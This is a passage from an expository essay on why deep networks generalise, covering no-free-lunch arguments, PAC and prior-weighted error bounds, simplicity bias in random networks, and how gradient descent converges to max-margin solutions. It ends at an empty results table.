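- Every wrong answer costs the same. Suppose instead that the labels are the numbers 0 to 9 and the penalty is the squared distance from the right one. Always answering 5 then has an average penalty of 8.5, while always answering 9 has one of 28.5.
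- The method receives only the data, without a set of candidate functions that someone has chosen to suit the task.
- The average gives every possible target the same weight.

The equal weighting does most of the work, and most of the dispute has been about it.

### Whether the uniform average matters

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that averaging uniformly over all targets assumes that learning is impossible. If all targets are equally likely, each unseen label is a coin flip no matter how many examples came before, so all methods tie. Wolpert had replied to this kind of criticism in 1996 that users must justify any other weighting before claiming that their method is better than chance. He also showed that methods tie when their performance is averaged over all possible weightings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert must also justify the uniform weighting, and that it is unclear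 what the probability of a learning task means.

They keep the weaker conclusion that every method that uses only data does badly on some task where another method does well. This conclusion needs no average. A textbook theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David is one instance. If a method sees at most half of the possible inputs, there is a yes/no target on which its expected error over all inputs is at least 1/4, although another method makes no errors on it. The 1/4 comes from an error of 1/2 on the unseen half. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) objects that this worst case spreads the inputs evenly over the whole space, which is unlikely with real data. It derives a replacement theorem in which the required number of examples depends on the Rényi entropy of the inputs, a measure of how widely they are spread.

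Wolpert's later position is closer to his critics' than the 1996 wording suggests. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) denies that the theorems are an argument for a uniform distribution, which he describes as a tool for proving other results. He emphasizes how well a method is aligned with the tasks people actually use it on, and adds that showing the real distribution to be non-uniform does not justify any particular method. This seems right, because if most real tasks gave opposite labels to nearly identical images, their distribution would be far from uniform, but a method that gave similar images the same label would do worse than guessing.

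Goldblum and colleagues found direct evidence that real tasks are not uniform draws by using trained networks to compress the labels of standard datasets. If a network gives the right label probability q, a standard coding scheme can store that label in about −log₂ q bits, so confident right answers take almost no space. The total size includes the bits for all the labels, a compressed copy of the network and the program that decodes it. Without compression, the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 take 50,000 × log₂10, or about 166,000 bits. If those labels were a uniform draw, the chance of a method saving 60,000 bits would be at most about one in 2^60,000. The researchers found large savings on CIFAR-10, on the 100-class CIFAR-100 and on most of a set of data tables from other fields.

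They also proved that random labels almost never allow such savings. With 99% probability, a classifier with a 10,000-bit description can lower its average loss on a million uniformly random ten-class labels by no more than about 0.3% compared with guessing. On this view, the no-free-lunch theorem describes tasks that hardly ever occur, and one general method can do well on many real tasks if it favours functions with short descriptions.

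Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute this but ask what the complexity is low relative to, and why. Appealing to past datasets raises the no-free-lunch problem again, because predicting the next task from past ones is also a learning problem. If all sequences of tasks are equally likely, then after any number of completed tasks, every possible next task remains equally likely. Evolution has the same problem. In their toy model, each creature computes a fixed function and dies if it gives a wrong answer. If the first generation's functions are drawn uniformly from all functions, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection helps only if the first generation already favours some functions.

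They propose favouring functions that have short programs when the programs can use all the information already at hand. They prove that a rival predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains extra information about the data. This limits how far realistic rivals can outperform the method, but it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. No computer can carry out the ideal method exactly.

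*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* raises a related objection to explanations based on simplicity. Its authors know of no theorem that links an individual model's simplicity to its success on new data, and the same model can be short or long depending on how it is encoded. They consider several reasons why simpler models might still do better: the world may be simple, people may collect and label data in ways that create simple patterns, or simplicity may help only in particular fields.

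Both objections are about what justifies expecting the next task to resemble earlier ones. Neither undermines the compression results, which are enough to reject the uniform average as a description of image datasets. But those results don't explain why training would produce the right function rather than another that fits the data.

### The number of examples a large class needs

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a class of candidate functions, and that their justification is relative to that class. This is why learning theory can recommend minimising the training error over maximising it without contradicting the no-free-lunch theorem. The simplest such guarantee covers a finite class:

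m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here m is the number of training examples, H is the class of functions the method can return, and |H| is the number of functions in it. ε is the tolerated error rate on new inputs, and δ is the tolerated chance of drawing a training set for which the guarantee fails. If m is at least this large, then with probability at least 1 − δ every function in H that fits the training set has an error rate of at most ε. The guarantee assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the same source as the new inputs.

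A function whose error is above ε gets a single example right with a chance below 1 − ε, and all m examples right with a chance below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most exp(−εm). There are at most |H| such functions, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H| × exp(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

If H contains every possible function for a yes/no task with N possible inputs, ln|H| is 0.69 × N. For a 10% error rate, the bound requires almost seven times as many examples as there are inputs, so it offers no advantage over a complete list of answers.

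For ResNet50, with its 819.2 million bits of weights, |H| is at most 2^819,200,000 and ln|H| is about 568 million. At ε = 0.1, the bound requires about 5.7 billion examples, and reducing δ to 1% adds only 46 more. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, less than 1/4,000 of that number. With that many images, the upper bound on the error rate is 443, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10% from ImageNet, the class could have at most about 2^185,000 functions, the maximum for a network with fewer than 6,000 32-bit weights.

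The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, so a network can succeed with fewer, but then something other than the size of its class must explain the success. In an experiment with 100 training examples, Mingard and colleagues limited learners to functions below a chosen complexity and then raised the limit. One learner drew uniformly from the functions that fit the data, and its error grew in proportion to the limit, as in the bound. For a network with a strong bias toward simple functions, the extra candidates made little difference to the error once the limit was high enough to include the target function.

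A small class would not be enough to explain success either. The guarantee holds for 2^185,000 functions chosen at random, but the chance that any of them fits the ImageNet labels is below 10^−3,700,000. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point with their function on the numbers 0 to 18. The straight lines a₁x + a₀ and the curves x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ (keeping only the remainder after division by 19) each form a class of 361 functions. Each class contains a function that fits the three examples, but one predicts that 0 goes to 0 and the other that it goes to 9. Because the classes are the same size, size gives no reason to prefer the line.

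A refinement of the bound, which Goldblum and colleagues use, replaces the size of the class with a weight P(h) for each function h. The weights add up to at most 1, and someone must fix them before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new inputs ≤ error on the training set + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)]

If all functions in the class have equal weight, ln(1/P(h)) equals ln|H|. If functions with short descriptions have more weight, a function with a 100,000-bit description can have a weight of about 2^−100,000, however large the class is. With ImageNet's 1.28 million examples, that function's error on new images would exceed its training error by at most about 16 percentage points.

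*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* notes that bounds of this kind can give useful numbers for real networks, but only when the functions that fit the data have high weight. A network's ability to learn from 1.28 million images therefore depends on whether the functions with high weight are the ones the task requires.

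## Which functions a network computes when its weights are random

A bound that gives each function its own weight can take those weights from the network's design. Programmers start training by setting every adjustable number in a network to a random value. The network already computes a function at that point, and random values produce some functions far more often than others.

### From weights to functions

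Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, use the term *parameter-function map* for the rule that takes a setting of the weights, θ, to the function f_θ that the network computes with it. Training changes θ, but success on new images depends only on f_θ. The *prior over functions* is

P(f) = the chance that f_θ = f when θ is drawn at random

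It is a "prior" because it is fixed before anyone looks at a training example. It depends on the network's design and on the distribution of the random weights, usually a bell curve centred on zero.

Drawing weights at random differs from drawing functions at random because some functions take up much more of weight space than others. For example, the network with eight adjustable numbers for images of two pixels can be set up to answer yes when its output is above zero and no otherwise. Its hidden neurons never go below zero, so if both outgoing weights are negative, the answer is no for every image, whatever the other six numbers are. When each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, this alone gives "always no" a chance of at least 1/4, compared with 1/16 in a uniform draw of functions. XOR has a much smaller share of weight space because it requires the incoming weights,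 the constants and the outgoing weights to match one another.

A single neuron without an added constant is simple enough for an exact calculation. It outputs yes when w₁p + w₂q is above zero, so the image (0,0) always gets a no. If both weights are positive, the other three images get a yes, and if both are negative, they all get a no. If the signs differ, one of (1,0) and (0,1) gets a yes, and (1,1) gets a yes only if the positive weight is larger in absolute value than the negative one. If both weights are drawn from the same bell curve, the chances of each function are as follows.

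| Function | Images that get a yes | P(f) | Uniform draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | none | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| At least one dark pixel | (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| First pixel dark | (1,0), (1,1) | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Second pixel dark | (0,1), (1,1) | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Only the first dark | (1,0) | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Only the second dark | (0,1) | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| The other ten functions | various | 0 | 10/16 |

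The number of images that get a yes is 0, 1, 2 or 3, each with chance 1/4. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that for any number of pixels k, every count from 0 to 2^k − 1 has chance 2^−k. The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies only their signs. Each of the 2^k sign patterns gives a different count, and all the patterns are equally likely.

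With seven pixels, "always no" therefore has a chance of 1/128, compared with 1/2^128 under a uniform draw. Seven functions output yes for exactly one image, and their combined chance is also 1/128. Many more functions output yes for about half of the images, but the combined chance for each exact number of yeses is still 1/128, so each of these functions is rarer on average. The same paper proves that in infinitely wide networks, extra ReLU layers strengthen this bias toward lopsided tables.

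An uneven prior makes it possible to predict unseen answers. Suppose the only training example is that (1,0) gets a yes. Half of all random neurons fit it, and three quarters of those also say yes to (1,1). Among all 16 functions, exactly half of those that fit the example do so. In general, for a training set S,

P(f given S) = P(f) / P(S)

for every function f that fits S, and zero for the rest. Here P(S) is the chance that a random network fits the whole training set. This is the distribution that results from guess and check, which means drawing random weights until a fitting model turns up.

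### A hundred million random networks

Seven black-or-white pixels give 128 possible images and 2^128 functions, about 3 × 10^38. That is too many functions to list, but a computer can quickly run a network on all 128 images and record its answers as a string of 128 bits, which identifies the function exactly. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this for up to ten billion random weight settings in networks with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025; preprint 2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues drew 100 million settings for networks of ten layers.

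If these had been uniform draws of functions, the chance of seeing any function twice in 100 million tries would have been about 10^−23. In fact the same functions came up again and again. When the researchers ranked them by frequency, the function in place r had a probability of about

P ≈ 1 / (88.7 × r)

where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. The frequencies of words in a language follow a similar curve, known as Zipf's law. According to this formula, the most common function accounts for about 1.1% of all random networks, or more than a million of the 100 million. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the curve fitted without any adjustment, and that with ReLU neurons the distribution of the weights made very little difference. They estimated that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since a sample of ten billion cannot show how often a function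 with a probability of 10^−30 occurs.

The common functions also had short descriptions. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the researchers estimated it with a method based on the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, a relative of the compression in zip files. The method reads the 128 answers in a fixed order and cuts them into words, starting a new word whenever the string stops repeating something that came earlier. For a table x of 128 answers, the complexity is

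K(x) = 7 × (number of words read forwards + number of words read backwards) / 2

The factor 7 is the base-2 logarithm of 128. The two constant tables are exceptions and get the value 7. The alternating table 0101…01 has three words (0, 1 and one long repetition), so its complexity is 7 × 3 = 21. Patternless tables have values up to about 179.

This measure is only a stand-in, and it has flaws. No table of 128 bits needs a description much longer than 128 bits, so the values near 179 are too high. The result also depends on the order of the images, and scrambling them would make some regular tables look irregular. Mingard and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with two other measures: how unequal the numbers of yes and no answers are, and the length of a logical formula for the function. The details changed, but the main pattern remained. They knew of no such comparison of measures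 for image collections like MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Why a common function must have a short description

A counting argument explains why a common function cannot be complex. Probabilities add up to one, so at most 1,000 functions can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more. To identify one of them, a program can describe the network's design and the distribution of its weights, rank all functions by P(f), and give the position of the one it wants. The position takes about ten bits. The design takes few bits too, even for a network with millions of weights, because the program does not need to store any particular weights. The function's complexity is therefore at most about log₂(1/P(f)) plus a constant for the design. Rearranged, this gives

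P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + constant)

With an estimate of complexity in place of the real thing, Valle Pérez and colleagues write it as

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK + b)

where a and b depend on the network and the measure but not on f. The number a corrects for the measure's scale. A rough rule from the 2019 paper on perceptrons divides the 128 bits of the table by the highest complexity, 179, which gives a value of about 0.7. The bound comes from earlier work by Dingle, Camargo and Louis on maps from inputs to outputs in general, and it also works for the map from RNA sequences to their folded shapes.

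The bound would hold even if all 2^128 functions had the same probability, so the argument doesn't show that a network has any bias. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues point this out, and add that the proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, so the success of the computable version still lacks a full explanation. For a single neuron, however, they prove that a bias exists without assuming one.

The bound is also only an upper limit. *Simplicity bias* therefore means that common functions are simple, but a simple function can still be rare. In a test with five pixels, Mingard and colleagues looked at the table that repeats 1001 eight times. This table has a short description (the answer is yes when the last two pixels are equal), yet none of 100 million random networks produced it. The function is the opposite of XOR applied to those two pixels, and a single neuron cannot compute it.

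### How strong the bias has to be

A preference for simple functions may still be too weak to matter, because complex functions are so numerous. About 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^−K, the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. If the probability falls a little more slowly, say as 2^(−0.8K), the network is more likely to compute a complex function than a simple one. The table shows the total probability of all functions at each level of complexity, relative to the total at K = 20.

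| Complexity K | Number of functions | Uniform draw | P(f) proportional to 2^(−0.8K) | P(f) proportional to 2^−K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 10^6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | about 10^18 | about 10^12 | 256 | 1 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | about 10^24 | 65,536 | 1 |

Mingard and colleagues measured a nearly flat distribution over complexity in their ordinary networks. To test whether this mattered for learning, they needed networks with a weaker bias toward simple functions. These are hard to make from ReLU neurons, because multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network by a positive number mostly rescales its output and leaves its yes/no answers unchanged. They instead used tanh neurons, which squeeze any sum into the range from −1 to 1, and drew the weights from a wider bell curve, raising its standard deviation from 1 to 8.

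Large weights push tanh neurons toward the ends of their range, and small differences between two images can then grow from layer to layer. Physicists call this the chaotic regime. In the limit of infinitely many infinitely wide layers and ever larger weights, the answers for different images become independent coin flips, so P(f) becomes uniform.

At a width of 8 the network was far from that limit. The researchers estimated that its simplest functions were each 10^25 times as likely as the average function. Even so, each would come up only about three times in 10^14 draws, because the average function has a probability of only 3 × 10^−39. In the ordinary network the most common function is about 10^36 times as likely as the average. Random networks with the wide distribution almost always computed complex functions.

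For each target function, the researchers then trained both kinds of network from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 images until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the networks with wide weights made many more test errors than the ordinary networks. They usually ended with a function more complex than the target, while the ordinary networks usually ended with a simpler one. The ordinary networks' advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and both kinds did badly on the most complex targets. The learner that drew uniformly from the functions that fit the training images stayed at chance on every target.

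A further test used one target, 100 training images and 10,000 trained networks. Those with wide weights produced only solutions with a complexity above about 70, and the ordinary ones produced only solutions below it. Both kinds had enough neurons to compute any of the 2^128 functions, so the difference did not come from what they could compute.

This comparison has a weakness, because training starts from the random weights, so widening the bell curve changes where the search begins as well as P(f). Mingard and colleagues reduced this doubt by predicting the outcome without using the search. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all images fits m random examples with a chance of about (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples, the chance is about 0.1% for a function that is wrong on 10% of images and about 5 × 10^−20 for one that is wrong on half of them. For each level of complexity, they calculated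 this chance from the best few functions and multiplied it by the share of random networks at that level. The product matched the main features of what the trained networks learned, for both widths and several sizes of training set.

### From seven pixels to photographs

A seven-pixel task is tiny. The evidence for a similar bias in larger networks comes partly from proof and partly from less direct measurements.

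De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved a version for very wide ReLU networks and images of n black-or-white pixels, where n is large. They asked how many pixels one has to change before the answer changes. In a uniform draw of functions, one well-chosen pixel is enough, since an image has n neighbours that differ from it in one pixel and about half of them have the other answer. For a random network, the nearest image with a different answer is on average at least

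√(n / (2π ln n))

pixels away. For images of 784 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, this is a little over four. The contrast is greater if the pixels change in random order. Two changes are then enough on average in a uniform draw, but simulated networks needed about n/3, which would be about 260 of the 784.

Each pixel contributes little to the output. In a wide ReLU network with random weights, changing one of n pixels shifts the output by at most about 2/√n of its typical size. The shifts point in random directions and partly cancel, so changing h pixels shifts the output by about 2√(h/n) of its typical size. The total shift reaches the output's typical size, and is likely to change the output's sign, only when h is around n/4.

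The *parity* function outputs yes when the number of dark pixels is even. A very short program can compute it, but changing any one pixel reverses the answer. De Palma and colleagues conclude that a random network computes parity with a probability that falls exponentially as n grows. Random networks therefore favour a particular kind of simple function, one whose output tends to stay the same when the input changes slightly. These functions have short descriptions, but so do many functions that are sensitive to small changes.

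The whole table can't be written out for photographs, so researchers look only at the answers on a sample. Valle Pérez and colleagues used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a four-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image. They compared the probability of a set of answers with its *critical sample ratio*, the share of images that lie very close to some input with a different answer. The more probable sets of answers had lower ratios. Mingard and colleagues trained plain networks on 1,000 MNIST digits and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and found that more widely spread weights and more tanh layers led to more errors on new images. When they replaced 25% or 50% of the MNIST labels with random ones, the ordinary network lost much of its advantage, as it had on the more complex seven-pixel targets. They could not repeat their calculation of the outcome at this size,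 so the evidence for images is that these results resemble those from the small system.

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) traces the study of random networks to early work on infinitely wide networks, whose random outputs follow a well-understood distribution called a Gaussian process. It also notes that transformers have a simplicity bias too. *Neural Redshift* (2024), by Teney and colleagues, focused on the parts of a network's design. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), it found that before training, an overwhelming share of a network's weight space belongs to functions of one characteristic level of complexity, which is often low. The level depends on the design, and ReLU appears to be the component that keeps it low in typical networks. This agrees with the seven-pixel experiments, where ReLU networks kept their simplicity bias and tanh networks could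 lose it.

### What the prior adds to the bound on errors

P(f) can serve as the weight in the refined bound on errors, because it is fixed before training. For a function f that fits all m training examples, that bound has a simpler form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error of f on new inputs ≤ [ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / m

The proof is the same as for the unweighted bound for a finite class, except that each function f gets the share δ × P(f) of the tolerated risk δ instead of an equal share. These shares still add up to δ. The chance that a function with error rate ε fits all m examples is at most exp(−εm), so setting exp(−εm) equal to δ × P(f) and solving for ε gives the formula.

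In the seven-pixel task with 64 examples and δ = 5%, the difference is large.

| P(f) of the function that fits | Bound on its error |
|---|---|
| 1/89, the most common function | 12% |
| 10^−4 | 19% |
| 10^−8 | 33% |
| 2^−128, as in a uniform draw | 143%, which says nothing |

The weighted bound can explain why the same network does well with true labels and badly with random ones. The unweighted bound cannot, because it depends on the size of the class and the number of examples, which are the same in both cases, while P(f) differs. There are 2^m ways to give yes/no labels to m images, and their probabilities under random weights add up to one, so a typical random labelling has a probability of about 2^−m or less. Any function that fits it is at least as rare. The weighted bound on that function's error is then at least ln 2, or 69%, which is higher than the 50% error rate of guessing.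 The bound can be much lower for true labels if a common function fits them.

It also explains why adding neurons need not hurt. A larger network can compute more functions, which raises ln|H|, but if the extra functions are all rare, the probabilities of the common ones hardly change. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect this on theoretical grounds once a network is large enough to compute every function of the task.

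A trained network may end at any of many fitting functions, so they used a related bound for the average error of all random networks that fit:

average error ≤ 1 − exp(−[ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1))

The bound is low when a random network has a relatively good chance of fitting the training set. For image datasets, that chance is far too small to measure by sampling random networks, so the researchers calculated it from the Gaussian process approximation. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the resulting bounds were fairly close to the real errors and rose and fell with them. Applying the bounds to trained networks requires assuming that SGD picks among the models that fit the training set roughly as guess and check would.

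These bounds do not say why a common function should fit the labels of real photographs.

### Tasks that do not suit the bias

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a preference for simple functions cannot help on average over all targets, so it must do harm on some, such as parity. Mingard and colleagues found that an ordinary network trained on 16 five-pixel images predicted parity worse than guessing. When trained on 100 of the 128 seven-pixel images, such a network learned parity well, so enough examples can overcome a bad prior.

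Real tasks can have the same problem in a milder form. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 datasets, replacing ReLU, the operation that each neuron applies, with a curve of about 50 points learned from the data. An inner loop trained a network with the curve held fixed, and an outer loop changed the curve to improve the network's score on examples that the inner loop had not used. Each round started with new random weights, which kept the curve from adapting to a single network. They measured a network's complexity by adding up how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between training inputs.

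Learned activation functions barely improved image classification. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. When networks had to give the digit in the same images as a number on a scale instead of choosing one of ten classes, ReLU networks did worse, and learned activation functions clearly improved the results. The better networks on this task also computed more complex functions, a link that was absent in ordinary classification.

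Results were similar for data in tables, such as business records. A small change in one column, for example from one day of the week to the next, can change the right answer abruptly, whereas similar photographs usually have the same label. On 16 such datasets, plain networks generally did worse than decision trees, which divide the data by a series of yes/no questions, but learned curves eliminated the difference. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and on some a low level worked well.

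These results support the view that ReLU networks do well on photographs because their prior suits photographs. They don't establish how widely this explanation applies, even among image tasks. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes examining image tasks by type instead of as one group.

Simplicity is only part of the match. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Teney and colleagues found that networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions reached different accuracies at the same level of complexity. The bound P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK + b) depends mostly on the function and little on the network, so it does not explain why the small Inception network did much better than the plain networks on new CIFAR10 images. Mingard and colleagues accept this limit. They think the simplicity bias explains, to a first approximation, why large networks generalise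 at all, but they expect the details of the design and of SGD to matter for why some generalise better than others.

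## How gradient descent searches

Random weights favour functions with short descriptions, but a random network almost never fits a large set of labelled photographs, so training has to search. Nobody can try every setting of the weights. ResNet50 has about 10^(247 million) possible settings, and a computer that had tested a billion per second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^27. Random guessing is also impractical for a large network, because the chance of hitting good weights is "vanishingly small" (Vegesna and Dahal, 2025, *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training*). Gradient descent instead examines only the settings along a single path.

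### The algorithm

A training program for SGD works as follows:

1. Set every weight to a small random number.
2. Take a few training examples, called a *batch*, and compute the network's average loss on them.
3. Compute the *gradient*, a list with one number for each weight. The number is the slope of the loss in that weight: how fast the loss rises as the weight increases.
4. Change every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
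5. Return to step 2 with the next batch, and stop after a set number of passes through the training set. One pass is an *epoch*.

In symbols, step 4 is

new w = w − η × ∇L(w)

where w is the list of weights, ∇L(w) is the gradient and η is the *step size*, or learning rate.

A model with two weights can be worked through by hand. It turns an input (x₁, x₂) into a score, s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and assigns the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)) to the label 1. Suppose there is one training example, the input (1, 2) with label 1, and both weights start at 0. The score is then 0, the probability of label 1 is one half, and the *logistic loss*, minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the right label, is ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

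The slope of this loss with respect to the score is the probability minus 1, which is −0.5. Raising w₁ by a small amount raises the score by the same amount, and raising w₂ by that amount raises the score by twice as much, so the gradient is (−0.5, −1). With a step size of 0.5, the new weights are (0.25, 0.5). The score is now 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25, the probability is 0.78, and the loss is 0.252. A second step gives the weights (0.361, 0.723) and a loss of 0.152. The steps shrink as the probability approaches 1, because the slope approaches 0.

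The first step lowered the loss by 0.441, but would have lowered it by 0.625 if the slope had stayed the same throughout. A gradient describes the loss only close to the current weights, so too large a step can raise the loss in a deep network.

Starting at zero works here because there are no hidden neurons. In a network with hidden layers, neurons that start with identical weights get identical gradients and stay identical, so programmers start from random weights.

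A standard recipe for ImageNet is 90 epochs with batches of 256 images. The 1,281,167 training images make 5,005 batches per epoch, so 90 epochs take about 450,000 steps.

### Why half a million steps can be enough

Each step changes all the weights at once, each in a direction that lowers the batch's loss. *Backpropagation* computes the slopes for all the weights with about as much computation as two extra evaluations of the network. Estimating them by nudging one weight at a time and recomputing the loss would take 25.6 million evaluations per step for ResNet50. Backpropagation starts with the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output and works back through the layers. At each layer it multiplies by the slopes of that layer's operation, as the example above multiplied −0.5 by the inputs 1 and 2, and it reuses the result for every earlier layer.

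In a large network, the nearest model that fits the training data often seems to be close to the starting weights. A linear model shows why size helps. Suppose it has P weights and every input value is 1 or −1. Changing each weight by 1/P, with a plus or minus sign to match its input, raises the score on one example by 1. This moves the weights a distance of 1/√P, which is 0.1 for 100 weights and 0.001 for a million. Fitting n examples that have little in common takes a move of about √(n/P). With 1,000 examples and a million weights, that is about 0.03, while typical starting weights have a length of about 1.

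Very wide neural networks can behave almost as if they were linear in their weights. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on this "lazy" regime, in which the weights stay near their starting values throughout training. The paper also relays an informal argument that the number of minima of the loss grows exponentially with a network's size, which makes gradient descent more likely to end at a minimum near its starting point. The random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this, since ordinary training from ordinary starting points found weights that matched even arbitrary labels.

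This evidence doesn't measure how close fitting models are to the starting weights in the networks people use. Zhang and colleagues showed that training reaches a fitting model, but they didn't show how far the weights move to get there. Many networks also leave the lazy regime and change their internal features substantially, and Pascanu and colleagues associate good generalisation with this "rich" regime. They cite evidence that training first jumps between separate valleys of the loss before settling into one. Later work has questioned an influential finding that the loss falls steadily along the straight line from the starting weights to the final ones. According to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, how quickly training escapes the influence of its starting point depends on the number of updates, the step size, the batch size and any penalty that shrinks the weights.

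Closeness also doesn't make a model good, since the poisoned models of Huang and colleagues lay near the path of ordinary training too.

### The gradient depends on the network's internals

At each step, SGD evaluates one model on a batch of training data, computes a gradient through every layer, and updates the parameters without checking whether the new model is better. Because the gradient comes from one batch, the loss on the whole training set sometimes rises. Harth's *Inner Alignment* describes SGD as measuring how well models do while treating them as black boxes, and as choosing a better one at each step. The black-box description fits the loss, which depends only on outputs, but not the gradient, which depends on the model's internals. The description of choosing a better model is inaccurate because SGD does not compare neighbouring models.

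The two-pixel XOR networks show how much the weights matter, even when the function is the same. Setting A and its rescaled version compute the same function. Suppose a higher output on the image (1,0) would reduce the loss, and the step size times the slope of the loss with respect to the output has magnitude 0.1 in both cases. After one step, the outputs are as follows.

| Network | Output on (1,0), before | After | Output on (1,1), before | After |
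|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 1 | 1.32 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Setting A, h₁ rescaled | 1 | 1.47 | 0 | 0.07 |

In setting A, h₁ has a value of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1. In the rescaled version, its value is 2 and its outgoing weight is ½. The output's slope with respect to the outgoing weight equals the neuron's value, and its slopes with respect to the incoming weights are proportional to the outgoing weight, so the same error changes the weights by different amounts in the two networks. After the update, the networks compute different functions, although they started with the same function and the same loss. The search therefore depends on how a network computes its outputs as well as on the outputs themselves.

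### Mutation and selection

A search that treats models as black boxes would make random changes to a model and keep those that improve its score. Evolution works roughly this way, and Harth warns that analogies between evolution and machine learning fail when they rely on the details of SGD. He estimates that evolution is a billionth as efficient as SGD, but gives no calculation.

Suppose a program changes all P weights at random, by the same small total distance as a gradient step, and keeps the change only if the loss falls. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so the average improvement per trial is about 0.4/√P of what the gradient step achieves, or about 1/12,700 for 25.6 million weights. A gradient step takes about as much computation as three evaluations of the loss, so by this estimate gradient descent is roughly 4,000 times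 as efficient. The advantage grows with the number of weights and also depends on the shape of the loss and the size of the steps.

Mutation and selection have one advantage over gradient descent because they don't need slopes. They can work directly on the share of wrong answers, which gradient descent can't use because most small changes to the weights leave it unchanged.

Evolutionary methods also become practical if the space is smaller. Vegesna and Dahal applied them to a network's activations, the values that its layers pass on, instead of to its weights. For each training image, their program kept a population of candidate activations, averaged pairs of the best ones, added random noise and selected the candidates that led to the right label. It did this layer by layer, starting with the first and largest layer, which had 57,600 values per image. A second network then learned by gradient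 descent to reproduce the selected activations. It came close to the accuracy of SGD on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but needed three times as many convolutional layers as the network used in the search. Gradient descent still set the weights in the body of this network, but it used the evolved activations as targets instead of the labels.

### Which fitting model gradient descent approaches

In the two-weight example, any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ above zero give the input (1, 2) the right label. Scaling up such weights brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the loss alone does not determine their direction, which could be (1, 0), (0, 1), (5, −2) or any other that meets this condition. Gradient descent from zero can only move the weights along the line through the origin and (1, 2), because every gradient is a multiple of the input.

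Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved a general version of this. It concerns linear models and data that are *linearly separable*, which means that some flat cut through the input space puts every yes on one side and every no on the other. The *margin* of a cut is its distance from the nearest training point. To shorten the formula, reverse the sign of every input whose label is no, so that a positive score is always correct. The cut with the largest margin then belongs to the shortest list of weights ŵ that gives every training input a score of at least 1. The theorem states that after t steps the weights are

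w(t) = ŵ × ln t + ρ(t)

where the remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than ln(ln t), so that its share of the total shrinks to nothing. The direction of the weights therefore tends to that of ŵ. This holds from any starting point, provided that the step size is small enough and that the loss falls off exponentially for confident right answers, as the logistic loss does.

The result is the same cut that a *support vector machine* finds, an older method that maximises the margin on purpose. Here nothing in the loss mentions a margin. (There is a small difference if the model also has an added constant, since gradient descent then treats the constant as one more weight to keep small.)

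No finite weights bring the loss to zero, so the weights keep growing. An example at distance m from the cut contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−m × length of w). When the length is 10, a point at distance 1 contributes e^(−10) and a point at distance 2 contributes e^(−20), about 22,000 times less. Before long, only the nearest points still move the weights. The direction of the weights is then a sum of those nearest inputs, each with a positive coefficient, which is the condition for the largest margin. The starting weights stop mattering because they stay the same size while the total added to them grows.

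The direction approaches this limit extremely slowly. For almost all datasets, the gap between the current direction and the final one shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, while the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls a thousandfold, but the gap only halves.

Soudry and colleagues use this to explain why further training can help even when the loss is already tiny. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR10 for 4,000 epochs and tracked its results on held-out validation images.

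| Epoch | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
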